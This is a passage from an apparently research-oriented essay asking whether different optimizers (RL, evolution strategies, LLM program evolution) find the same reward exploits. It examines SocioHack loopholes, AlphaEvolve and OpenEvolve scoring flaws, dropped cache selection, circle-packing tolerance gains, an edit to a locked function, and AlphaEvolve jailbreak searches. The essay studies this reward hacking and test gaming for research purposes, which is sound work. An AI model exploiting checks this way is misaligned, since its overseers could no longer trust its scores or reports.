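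They also tested how well the plans survive new rules. They pooled the plans from the different methods and, in each of five rounds, closed the loophole that appeared in the most surviving plans. RL's plans lasted much longer than the evolved ones, many of which failed together after a few loopholes were closed. By the repair test, plans that fail together share a flaw, so the evolved plans probably exploited only a few flaws, though they looked varied.

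The procedure may favour RL because it trained the model against a growing list of patches, which gave the model practice in writing plans that get past them. The researchers' pseudocode for evolutionary prompting also has no step that rescores old plans when a new patch is added, so a plan could remain a parent after its loophole had closed and pass that loophole on.

RL's plans were also sometimes less varied than they looked. In five environments, the researchers continued training for 100 rounds and counted between 12 and 65 unique loopholes per environment. Many later plans used the same mechanism as earlier ones, with only the wording changed to comply with the latest patches. A broader definition of a loophole would have produced a much smaller count.

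### Changing the model and the training settings

The researchers also ran RL on four other open-weight models, with between 4 and 26 billion parameters.

| Starting model | Recall with RL on the historical set |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (main experiment) | 61.25% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 51.88% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.56% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 46.88% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 46.25% |

Every model rediscovered about half of the known loopholes, so the result isn't specific to one model. But all four of the other models did worse with RL than Qwen3-30B-A3B did with plain sampling. With RL, the weakest of them found 48 fewer loopholes than Qwen3-30B-A3B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B itself, evolutionary prompting found 25 fewer than RL. The starting model therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between those two methods. Only RL was tried on the other models, so it might not beat the other methods on them.

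The training *temperature* controls how randomly a language model picks its tokens, which makes it a form of action noise. On three historical environments, average recall rose from 0.57 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.70 at the normal setting of 1.0 and 0.80 at 1.5. The search view predicts this rise if random tokens help RL come across exploits. But the experiment is small, since the difference between the lowest and highest recall is seven loopholes out of 30.

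A KL penalty made almost no difference in the same three environments. Average recall stayed between 0.67 and 0.73 at every penalty strength from 0.001 to 0.5, compared with 0.70 without a penalty. But in the conciseness experiment, a small penalty stopped the nonsense. The starting model's existing behavior probably explains the difference. Qwen would almost never answer a simple question with random symbols, but one-pass sampling shows that it readily writes plans that use loopholes.

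The researchers also multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit but barely changed how many known loopholes RL eventually found. This favours the environment view, since the gaps in the rules remained and the search still reached them.

### The simulator and the judge

Gemini-3-flash simulates the outcomes, writes the patches, matches the plans to amendments and rates the plans' quality, so an error in the model could affect every figure. The researchers checked two of these jobs by hand. For the matching, two annotators read 100 plan-amendment pairs and agreed on 83. A third annotator settled the other 17, and Gemini-3-flash agreed with the final human verdict on 93 of the 100 pairs.

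That is good agreement for single pairs, but recall magnifies false matches because a loophole counts as found if any one of a method's plans matches it. If the judge wrongly matched 2% of unrelated pairs, a method with 30 plans would have a 45% chance of getting credit for any given loophole it had missed. Methods with more distinct plans would benefit most.

The automatic checks in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* avoid this problem. The paper also shows that using a flaw doesn't always help the agent. Reading a planted solution file reliably raised agents' win rates, but triggering planted bugs in a game's logic sometimes gained them little. Regulations written in ordinary language don't allow such a clean test.

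Annotators checked whether the simulator had correctly identified the actions in 64 plans, and they judged it correct in 89.8% of their labels. This check did not test whether the simulator predicts the consequences of those actions correctly. The researchers also tested whether the plans exploit Gemini's preferences instead of the regulations. They showed the policy model pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, and they take this as evidence that the loopholes are in the rules.

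This test is weaker than it looks, because an optimizer can exploit a flaw without predicting it. The program-repair system that returned an empty list had no representation of how its tests worked. Selection and weight updates can favour whatever the simulator rewards, even if the model can't describe it. The test also used only plans from the RL runs, although the evolved plans are more likely to have exploited flaws in the simulator.

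### Memory and discovery

The historical loopholes were public knowledge before anyone trained these models. In an environment about pharmaceutical patents, the first patches in the RL run resembled a 2003 reform, later ones resembled a 2013 court decision, and still later ones resembled bills that the US Congress has not passed. The researchers see this as RL retracing the history of the regulation and then going beyond it. But people had already written about all of these reforms, including the proposed ones, and Gemini-3-flash wrote the patches, so either model could have drawn on its training data.

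The prompts also ask for as many points as possible under the rules, which is close to asking for a loophole. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 460*, calls the high scores "totally unsurprising" and describes the tasks as mostly tests of capability. If so, SocioHack measures a model's skill at gaming rules more than how readily optimization leads it to game them.

The fictional environments are some evidence that models do more than recall known loopholes, because nobody had written about the regulations of an invented guild. Their loopholes still follow familiar patterns, such as crowding just below a threshold, which a model could know in general terms. *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) provides better evidence from outside the benchmark. It quotes a project that used language models to search German law and found a substantial number of vulnerabilities that its researchers believed nobody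 had recorded before. The researchers also note that courts neutralize most exploits by interpreting the law, a defence that SocioHack's simulator leaves out.

Asking the untrained model to list the loopholes it knows for each regulation would give a baseline for what it can recall from memory. If that list covered most of the 172 loopholes that one-pass sampling found, agreement between the methods would be weak evidence about how they search. The researchers did ask the model questions like this, but only to measure how often it refused to answer.

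## Language models that write programs or reward functions

The judge in SocioHack was a language model, so some of the loopholes it counted may not have been real. In LLM-driven program evolution, ordinary code usually computes the score, and researchers can often trace an exploit to a single line. But most of the known exploits come from tasks on which researchers ran only program evolution. Mathematical construction problems are an exception, because researchers have tried both program evolution and reinforcement learning on them.

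### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's scoring code

Georgiev and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was scoring code that checked a condition at only some points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the code checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function $-\sin^2(10\pi x)$ passes because it is zero at those points, but it is negative everywhere between them. Another cause was scoring that relied on cheap language models, whose answers were unreliable.

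A finer grid of points shrinks this gap but doesn't close it. *math discovery at scale*, an essay on the same experiments, describes a better remedy. AlphaEvolve could choose its own grid as long as the score conservatively allowed for the error the grid might cause, so that a program would have little to gain from a coarse grid.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. To test the probes, they had AlphaEvolve search for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request. In early runs, some jailbreaks were so long that they crashed the servers running the model. The metric counted a missing response as a success, so a crash scored as well as a working jailbreak. Kramár and colleagues mitigated the problem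 by counting a missing response as a failure.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to design the probes. The main difficulty was noise, because a probe's measured error depends partly on the random seed used to train it. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs. If all of them were equally good and the noise were normally distributed, the best-looking one would still appear about 3.5 standard deviations better than it was. They reduced the noise by training each design several times. Any optimizer that keeps its single best candidate can mistake a lucky result for a better design. ES is less prone to this because one lucky copy contributes only part of an average.

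In the probe search, two of AlphaEvolve's designs resembled MultiMax, one of the researchers' own designs, which uses the highest-scoring token instead of an average over all tokens. People and program evolution can therefore converge on legitimate solutions too, and a shared exploit needs no special explanation if it is the best answer the score allows. Neither of these searches was compared with a reinforcement learning run, so they don't show whether RL would also have crashed the servers.

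### One missing check and three identical exploits

While a language model processes a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, to evolve programs that decide which tokens to keep. It scored each program by how well the model answered questions with the reduced cache.

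The scoring code did not check how many tokens a program kept. In two of four runs, the best program scored 95.6, close to the 95.7 of the model with its full cache. Both programs were supposed to discard 88% of the tokens but discarded none. The original code ordered the tokens so that the $k$ best came last, then selected them with the expression `[-k:]`. The evolved programs lacked this expression and returned the whole list. With it restored, they scored 68.2 and 27.0, well below the 84.6 of the best program that did not use this exploit.

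The same thing happened in a longer run of 1,500 iterations, but in a different part of the code. Comments in the starting program marked the selection step as locked and only the token-scoring formula as editable. At iteration 1,073, the best program scored 90.7 without an exploit. By iteration 1,264, the best program scored 95.6 and had dropped `[-k:]` from the locked step. OpenEvolve did not enforce the lock, and the prompt did not mention it, so this edit is not evidence that the language model knowingly broke a rule.

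Poudel and colleagues describe these as two structurally different exploits of the same gap. The edits are in different places, but the programs behave identically because each keeps every token. In the repair test, checking the number of tokens stops all three programs, while enforcing the lock stops only the one from the longer run, which needed both flaws.

Here a shared flaw led to shared behaviour, but the three carts that collected points from the beam used one flaw in three different ways. The difference may be how many high-scoring uses a flaw has. With the check missing, a program could also have kept twice its allowance of tokens, but it would probably have scored less than one that kept them all, so selection favours keeping them all. Two optimizers that find the same flaw should end up with the same behaviour when one use of it clearly scores highest and both can find that use.

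Whether optimizers can reach this exploit depends on how the solution is represented. In program text, the exploit requires deleting only five characters, which a language model can easily do by accident. If PPO trained a neural network to score the tokens and fixed code then selected the best $k$, no setting of the weights could keep all the tokens.

The four shorter runs also show that a single run establishes little. They used the same optimizer and starting program with different settings, and only two found the exploit. As with SocioHack, a difference between one evolutionary run and one RL run could therefore be due to chance. Poudel and colleagues used only OpenEvolve, so they did not make even that comparison.

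### Circle packing with and without training

In one popular test problem, a program has to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square so as to maximize the sum of their radii. Researchers have used both program evolution and *test-time RL*, which trains a language model on the single problem being solved.

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) runs the same system with and without reinforcement learning. In both versions, a language model with eight billion parameters edits programs from a database. In the version with reinforcement learning, GRPO also updates the model's weights after each batch of 512 programs. Both versions use the same scoring code, so this comparison is much cleaner than those on Atari games or GPU code.

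To allow for rounding errors, that scoring code accepts circles that overlap or stick out of the square by up to one millionth. A program could exploit this tolerance by enlarging every radius in a perfect packing by half a millionth. Across 26 circles, this would add 13 millionths to the score.

To tell whether a program exploited the tolerance, one needs to know the best score without it. Wang and colleagues' strict record is 2.63598308. *EvoDuet* (2026), which combines program evolution with web searches, reports a packing with the same score to eight decimal places. TTT-Discover, the test-time RL method in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), reached 2.635983, as did the second version of AlphaEvolve. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) describes another RL method that stopped at the same value. Because so many searches stopped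 there, a higher score is suspicious.

| Search | Tolerance, in millionths | Best score | Amount above the strict record, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThetaEvolve with RL, 65 batches | 1 | 2.6359857 | 2.6 |
| ThetaEvolve without RL, 65 batches | 1 | 2.6359831 | 0 |
| ThetaEvolve without RL, 100 batches | 1 | 2.6359834 | 0.3 |
| ShinkaEvolve, which has no training | 0.1 | 2.6359833 | 0.2 |

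RL apparently achieved about a fifth of the gain that the tolerance allows. Program evolution without training gained much less, but it also slightly exceeded the strict record, both in ThetaEvolve's longer runs and in ShinkaEvolve, another open-source system. Both kinds of optimizer therefore seem to have exploited the same flaw in much the same way.

These results don't show that RL is more prone to this exploit. Each row for ThetaEvolve is the best of three runs. The three RL runs averaged 2.6359840, so the other two must have scored almost exactly the strict record, and nearly all of the excess over that record came from one run. The gain may also have been accidental, since numerical solvers often leave errors of about this size. Wang and colleagues treat packing with the tolerance as a separate task and don't call it an exploit. They shrink the circles slightly before claiming a record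 on the strict task.

Both methods would still favor such a tiny gain. If 15 programs in a GRPO group reach the strict record and one scores 2.6 millionths more, dividing by the standard deviation gives that program an advantage of about +3.9. A database that ranks programs by score would also put it first. Once candidates are all close to the best honest score, exploiting a tolerance that looks negligible to a person can become the main difference between them.

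The exploit is easy to prevent. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) uses a checker that shares no code with the evolved programs, allows no overlap, and shrinks the circles to remove rounding errors. In TTT-Discover and in *CURIO* (2026), a later test-time RL method, a packing that fails the validity check gets a reward of 0. The exact position of the limit therefore matters, because a packing just inside it gets about 2.636.

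### Problems where no exploit appeared

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also compared TTT-Discover, OpenEvolve and plain sampling on three other problems, using the same model and 25,600 samples for each method. In each problem, a program proves a bound on a mathematical constant by constructing a step function, which is constant on each of many short intervals. TTT-Discover found the best bound on all three problems. OpenEvolve found a worse bound than plain sampling on one problem, but its prompts grew so long that many of the model's responses were cut off.

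They report no exploits from any of the three, and the form of the problem helps explain why. Combining two step functions as these problems require gives a curve made of straight segments, whose highest point must lie where two segments meet. Checking only those points therefore gives the exact maximum and leaves no gap to exploit. Davide Torlo, a mathematician who reviewed two of the results, describes this kind of check as straightforward. The leaky checks in Georgiev and colleagues' experiments also tested finitely many points, but they could miss what the functions did between those points. The environment view correctly predicts the lack of exploits here, but this is an easy prediction because the check has no flaw to exploit.

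A related problem did have a flaw, but the two methods never faced it together. In the third autocorrelation inequality, a program chooses the step heights $h_1,\dots,h_n$. The code then combines the function with itself to get values $c_k$, and the aim is to make the largest of these as small as possible, ignoring signs. Wang and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's code took the absolute value in the wrong place. It computed the left-hand expression instead of the right-hand one:

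$$\left|\frac{2n\,\max_k c_k}{\left(\sum_i h_i\right)^2}\right| \qquad\qquad \frac{2n\,\max_k |c_k|}{\left(\sum_i h_i\right)^2}$$

If the values range from −3 to 1, the wrong formula uses the maximum, 1, while the right one uses the largest absolute value, 3. A program can therefore lower its score under the wrong formula by making the large values negative. AlphaEvolve's function scored 1.4557, an apparent improvement on the human record of 1.4581, but it scores substantially worse under the right formula.

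If the goal was to improve the inequality as stated, AlphaEvolve's function was an exploit. But the human construction also does much worse under the correct formula. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that two closely related problems had been confused, so it would be unfair to accuse the mathematicians of gaming a score. Wang and colleagues corrected the formula before running ThetaEvolve, which reached 1.4930 with RL and 1.5084 without. Because the flaw was fixed first, as with the GPU benchmarks, nobody knows whether RL would have exploited it.

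### An exploit that pays only during training

ThetaEvolve also guards against an exploit that would matter much more with RL than without it. When a program's score is already near the record, almost every edit makes it worse, so a language model that returns the parent program unchanged scores higher than it would with most attempts to improve it. GRPO would reinforce this copying, much as it reinforced copies of the PyTorch reference during Kevin's training to write GPU code.

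In pure program evolution, a copy only wastes one attempt, because the database already contains the program and the model's weights stay fixed. The incentive to copy therefore hardly affects this optimizer, though it affects the other one in the same environment. Defenders of the search view usually focus on which exploits a method can find. Here the methods also differ in what they learn, since both can produce the same behaviour equally often at first but only one will learn to repeat it.

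Wang and colleagues removed the incentive by giving unchanged programs a reward of −0.3. They extended the penalty to copies of any program in the database, because RL could otherwise teach the model to memorize earlier successes. They also kept the scoring code in a file that the evolved programs could not change, which prevents the kind of edit that OpenEvolve made to a locked function. These precautions make ThetaEvolve a better research tool, but they remove some of the differences that a study of exploits would measure.

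### Two loops in automated reward design

In automated reward design, the language model writes the reward function instead of the solution, and exploits can arise in either of two loops. In Eureka's inner loop, PPO may exploit a written reward, for example by training a robot to stand still and collect a large bonus for staying upright. The outer loop discards that reward if the robot does badly on a separate fitness score, but keeps any reward whose exploit also raises that score.

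Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with rewards written by human experts on 29 simulated robot tasks, using PPO for both. Eureka's rewards led to better results on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. These figures are based on the fitness score, so they can't be used to detect exploits of that score. A smaller test suggests that the score left something out. When a person's written feedback guided the rewards for a running humanoid, 15 of 20 people preferred the resulting gait to the one Eureka found without feedback, although the robot ran more slowly.

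Combining two rewards can also lead to an exploit. In 2023, Martin Klissarov and colleagues introduced Motif, which asks a language model to compare pairs of messages from the dungeon game NetHack and turns the model's preferences into a reward. One task was to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Agents trained on both Motif's reward and the task's own reward learned to kill and eat a monster that causes hallucinations, then stay near another monster until it looked like the Oracle. This counted as reaching the Oracle because the task's success check relied on what the screen displayed.

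Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, because each reward led to acceptable behaviour when used alone. The success check was flawed whether or not Motif's reward was added, but that reward probably helped the agent survive long enough to find the trick. The learning method was the same under each reward, but it exploited the flaw under only one of them.

Eureka and Motif don't test whether different optimizers find the same exploits, because they change the reward, which is part of the environment, and keep the learning method fixed. They show how much exploits depend on the environment, as expected under the environment view, but not whether ES would have found the same exploits as PPO.

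Eureka could support such a test with little extra work. A run trains policies on 80 written rewards and records the fitness of each, so an experimenter could use the logs to count how often PPO raised the written reward while fitness fell, then train ES on the same 80 rewards. Eureka's outer loop discards rewards that PPO exploits at the expense of fitness, but it does not test which ones ES would exploit. If ES gets stuck on rewards that survived this selection, as it did on the standard upright bonus, that would be strong evidence for the search view. If ES fails mainly on the rewards that PPO also exploited, the environment view would be the better explanation.

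## Are the compared optimizers independent of one another?

Training ES on the 80 rewards already used to train PPO would give both optimizers the same environments. They could still find the same exploits for another reason, such as a shared network design, which would make their agreement weaker evidence about the environment.

### How much a second optimizer adds

Suppose a researcher thinks rocking in the doorway is equally likely to be easy to find or to suit only some optimizers. Each optimizer finds it 90% of the time if it's easy, and 30% of the time if it suits only some. When ES finds the exploit, the odds that it is easy rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If PPO finds it too, and the two runs are independent, the odds rise to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

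Suppose that both optimizers start from the same network, and that with probability $c$ this alone makes PPO repeat whatever ES did. If each optimizer finds the exploit with probability $p$, both find it with probability $p\,[c+(1-c)p]$.

| Chance that PPO just repeats ES | Both find it, if easy | Both find it, if it suits only some | Probability that it is easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 90% |
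| 0.5 | 0.855 | 0.195 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 75% |

In the last row, the PPO run adds nothing to what the ES run had already shown.

Disagreement between optimizers is easier to interpret when they share a starting point. If ES and GRPO start from the same language model and only one of them exploits the reward, the starting model alone can't explain the difference. So researchers should keep everything else the same to test whether the update rule matters, but vary as much as possible to learn how widely an exploit recurs. Most comparisons so far keep some things the same and vary others.

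### ES as REINFORCE applied to parameters

ES and policy-gradient methods have some of their mathematics in common. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest policy-gradient method. It raises the average reward $R(x)$ over random draws $x$ from a distribution $p_\theta$. Writing that average as an integral and using $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta\nabla\log p_\theta$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R(x)] = \int R(x)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

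Normally $x$ is the sequence of actions in an episode. But $x$ can also be the network's whole parameter vector, drawn once per episode from a Gaussian distribution with centre $\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then $x=\theta+\sigma\epsilon$, and

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)=\frac{x-\theta}{\sigma^2}=\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}.$$

Substituting this into the first formula and averaging over $n$ noisy copies gives

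$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[F]\approx\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

which is the direction of the ES update. OpenAI's ES is therefore REINFORCE with a single "action" per episode, the choice of a network. In practice the match is not quite exact, because Salimans and colleagues replace the raw scores with ranks.

OpenAI's ES and policy-gradient methods use versions of the same gradient estimator, so they aren't fully independent when they find the same exploit. Their estimates still differ in variance. Salimans and colleagues explain that the variance of the ordinary REINFORCE estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps in an episode, because every step adds a random choice, while the corresponding term for ES doesn't grow. Discounting and value functions reduce this problem for policy gradients, but they can bias the estimate when actions have long-lasting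 effects.

Canonical ES is less closely related to PPO than OpenAI's ES is, because it averages only the best copies, and the noise vectors of the others have no effect on the update. OpenAI's ES tests each noise vector together with its opposite, and a poor copy pushes the network in the opposite direction. An exploit found by both canonical ES and PPO would therefore be somewhat better evidence for the environment view than one found by both OpenAI's ES and PPO. On Q\*bert, only canonical ES is known to have found the bug.

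### Networks, language models and training text

The Atari studies also reused each other's networks. Salimans and colleagues trained DeepMind's Atari networks, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues used the original DQN network design, changing only its activation function and normalization. They also kept the usual input, the last four sampled frames as small grey images, and in most games the agent chose a new action only every fourth frame. No optimizer with this setup can find an exploit that needs finer timing or depends on remembering something that left the screen half a second ago.

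Using the same network for every optimizer can still favour one of them. When Salimans and colleagues added noise to DeepMind's networks, in some games the resulting policy took the same action whatever was on the screen. They fixed this with a form of normalization that made the untrained network more sensitive to small changes in the image. Without it, ES might have seemed unable to find many exploits, even though the obstacle was a network designed for gradient training.

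Language models have much more in common, because different companies train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. For 349 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

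Forecasting errors show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training text, similar architectures and similar training on human feedback as causes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that, in a small sample of 46 questions, models from different providers sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence.

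*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained several language models in one reinforcement learning environment. Qwen2.5, OLMo and Llama 3 models with seven or eight billion parameters all ended with hacking rates between 45% and 50%, while a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters reached only 8%. The similar rates of the three larger models could mean that any capable model finds this exploit, as the environment view predicts, or that the three developers' models had learned much the same things from similar text, and the rates alone can't show which.

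Experiments that nominally use the same base model can still differ greatly in how readily the model exploits a flaw. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tasks 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a version further trained with reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. According to the survey, such rates depend on the task and on the software around the model.

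Training text can also describe the exploits themselves. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work at Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues, trained models on documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to hack rewards but demonstrated no hacks. The models then hacked more or less depending on what the documents said. Published accounts of exploits could have a similar effect on later models. The SOL-ExecBench agents hid work on untimed GPU streams in 2026, the year after the CUDA-L1 paper explained that trick with sample code. The agents' language models may have been trained on text about it, in which case the second discovery was partly a copy of the first. An experimenter could rule this out by using a flaw that nobody had described when the model was trained.

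Prompts can pass on the same information more directly. Li and colleagues told CUDA-L1's model not to reuse earlier results or change the sizes specified in the task. These rules forbid two of the exploits that appeared in training, but the model might not have considered those exploits without reading the rules.

### Hybrids of evolution and reinforcement learning

Some systems combine the kinds of optimizer being compared. CUDA-L1 trains its model with GRPO and also selects two earlier programs to include in each prompt. It groups stored programs by score, picks two groups (favoring higher scores), and takes one program from each. A successful program therefore influences later ones both by changing the model's weights and by appearing in prompts.

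Li and colleagues measured how much this selection contributes to legitimate speed. These are average speedups over PyTorch on the 250 tasks.

| Method | Average speedup |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary search without training, best of four models | 1.41 |
| GRPO without example programs | 2.41 |
| GRPO with randomly chosen examples | 2.14 |
| GRPO with examples selected by score | 3.12 |

Random examples lowered the average and selected ones raised it, so the evolutionary part of the system contributes to the results. It could also have helped exploits spread. In the early runs, 82 programs used the timing flaw. The trick may have spread through the weights, the prompts or both, and the published count doesn't separate these.

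CUDA-L1 uses reinforcement learning and the SOL-ExecBench agents search without training, but both show a language model earlier successful programs and ask for better ones. Their match, the best found on GPU code, is therefore weaker evidence that different optimizers find the same exploits. ThetaEvolve's reinforcement learning runs on circle packing have the same problem, since they also draw on a database of programs. GRPO without examples would be a cleaner comparison. CUDA-L1 includes such a run but doesn't report its exploits separately.

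### Unequal budgets

Optimizers also differ in ways that nobody intended to test, and these differences can skew a comparison. The designers of the walking robots fitted the reward to one method, and unequal budgets cause a similar problem. If each million tokens gives a search a 10% chance of finding an exploit, a search with three million tokens finds one 27% of the time and a search with 18 million finds one 85% of the time. The second search would look far more prone to exploits, even though both have the same chance of finding one per million tokens.

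A sixfold gap like this is realistic. Researchers usually give evolutionary search and the methods they compare it with the same number of candidate programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) replayed 600 logged runs of three systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks. An evolved candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompt contains earlier programs and grows as the search continues. Plain sampling, which writes each program from the task description alone, used 4,000 to 6,000 tokens per program. Evolution therefore used about six times as many tokens as sampling for the same number of candidates. When both had the same number of tokens, and after the researchers removed exploits, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons.

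The same caution applies to SocioHack, because 60 plans probably cost different amounts under each of its methods.

No single measure of training budget is fair to every optimizer. On Atari games, Salimans and colleagues found that evolution strategies needed between three and ten times as much game data as A3C to match its results, but only about a third of the computation for the same amount of data, because the method computes no gradients through the network and has no value function. Which method a comparison favours therefore depends on whether it matches game frames or computation. For exploits, the number of episodes or tested programs seems the most relevant measure, because each one is a chance to find a flaw, but a study should report computation too.

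How an optimizer's budget is divided into runs also matters. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) ran the same three systems 40 times on each task, with 200 steps per run. On one task, planning how to send data between cloud servers, EvoX ranked last on a single run and first on the best of 40. Many short runs are good for finding an exploit that a lucky run can reach early. They would not have reached the exploit in the long OpenEvolve run, which started keeping every token in the cache only after more than a thousand steps.

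### Exploits that nobody looked for

A small study can easily miss an exploit, as one of the five tasks shows. A program has to order 300 database transactions, in three batches of 100, so that they finish quickly. The scoring code checks that no transaction appears twice but not that all of them appear. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs produced programs that scheduled only one transaction from each batch and dropped the other 297. Their best score was 21,277, while the best program that scheduled all 300 scored 4,386. OpenEvolve's best program used the same flaw but left out only about 45 transactions. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300.

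A study with three AdaEvolve runs would have had about a 15% chance of including either of the extreme runs, and someone would still have needed to notice it. To find the exploits, Oved and colleagues had to rerun the winning programs and count the transactions, because the logs contained only the score. In the cloud task, some programs lowered their bill by giving the simulator false prices. Rerunning those programs reproduced the false bill, so the researchers had to compare the prices with those in the original network.

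Most published exploits are found because a score or a video looks strange, so optimizers whose runs are watched more closely seem worse than others. Suppose ES and PPO each exploit a reward in 30% of runs. If the ES researchers watch every run, while the PPO researchers watch only record-breaking runs and so find a third of the exploits, the published rates will be 30% and 10%. Someone who has read about an exploit under one optimizer will also look for it under the next, which distorts how often the optimizers appear to find the same exploits.

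A full audit with a stated rule avoids much of this. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, had language models read every trial and people check each exploit the models reported. An attempt counted only if the agent carried it out and its commands showed its purpose, but it still counted if it failed or the agent later undid it. The researchers published eleven borderline cases separately. This rule suits language-model agents but would need changing for a comparison with ES, because a robot that stands still issues no commands that reveal a purpose, and a program that drops a line of code by accident may exploit a flaw as effectively as one that drops it deliberately.

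### What a missing exploit can establish

If an optimizer exploits a flaw in a fraction $p$ of its runs, the chance of seeing no exploit in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

After three clean runs, the 95% upper limit on an optimizer's exploit rate is 63%. That is all the evidence the OpenAI ES runs on Q\*bert provide, and an optimizer that exploits a flaw more often than not could easily produce it. The limit is 22% for the twelve clean ES runs on the conciseness reward and about 10% for 30 clean runs. These limits assume that checks catch every exploit. If they catch only half, the limit for 30 runs rises to 19%.

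Showing that two optimizers differ takes even more runs. Suppose one finds an exploit in one of three runs and the other finds it in none of three. If both were equally likely to find it, the one success could just as easily have come from either, so the result is no evidence of a difference. With ten runs each, if one optimizer never found the exploit, the other would have to find it at least five times for the difference to pass the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. By that standard, the contrast between walking and standing robots can be convincing with ten runs per method, but the Q\*bert result can't.

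Even 40 runs per method may be too few when an exploit is rare. On the transaction task, AdaEvolve dropped most of the work in two of 40 runs and EvoX in none. If both had the same underlying rate, both cases would occur in AdaEvolve's runs about a quarter of the time. The comparison between language models is equally uncertain. Across the three systems, the winning programs left out transactions in 3 of 120 runs with GPT-5 mini and in none of 118 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Gemini result is compatible with a rate of up to 2.5%, which is the rate observed with GPT-5 mini.

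### Estimating the exploits that nobody has found

Researchers can also use two lists of exploits to estimate how many exploits are missing from both. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from wildlife research, where biologists mark and release some animals, then check what share of a later catch has marks.

Suppose ES finds eight exploits in an environment, PPO finds six, and four are on both lists. ES found four of PPO's six, or two-thirds. If PPO's list is a fair sample of all the exploits, ES found two-thirds of the total, which must then be 12. In general, if the lists have $n_1$ and $n_2$ entries and $m$ in common, the estimate is

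$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{8\times 6}{4}=12.$$

The two lists together contain ten different exploits, so about two remain undiscovered.

The formula assumes that finding an exploit with ES makes it no more or less likely that PPO will find it too. Suppose the environment has ten further exploits that require finer timing than the common network allows. Neither optimizer can find them, so the lists and the estimate stay the same, while the true total is 22. Shared causes usually bias the estimate downwards like this, while specialization biases it upwards. If ES finds mostly wide exploits and PPO mostly brief ones, their lists might have only one entry in common, and the formula would give 48. The search view therefore predicts an overestimate and shared training an underestimate, and two lists alone can't show which bias is larger.

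We could measure this bias with SocioHack's answer key, which lists 320 known loopholes. RL found 196 of them and evolutionary prompting found 171. If they had 144 in common, for example, the formula would give a total of 233, which is more than a quarter too low.

Software testers have dealt with the same problem for decades. In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills proposed planting defects in a program and using the share that testers found to estimate how many real ones remained. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) reports a standard objection that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. The same could be true of exploits that researchers plant in test environments.

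Later methods compare the lists of several inspectors instead. Briand and colleagues tested these methods on documents that had known defects and that NASA professionals had inspected separately. The methods usually underestimated the number of defects, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best methods were those that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others. Most comparisons of optimizers include only two optimizers, so any estimate from the overlap in their exploits would be rough at best.

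Chun (2006), in *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model*, drops the capture–recapture assumption that inspectors are independent and uses the correlations between them to estimate how many errors they missed. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) treats batches of reports from paid crowd workers as successive captures and predicts the total number of bugs.

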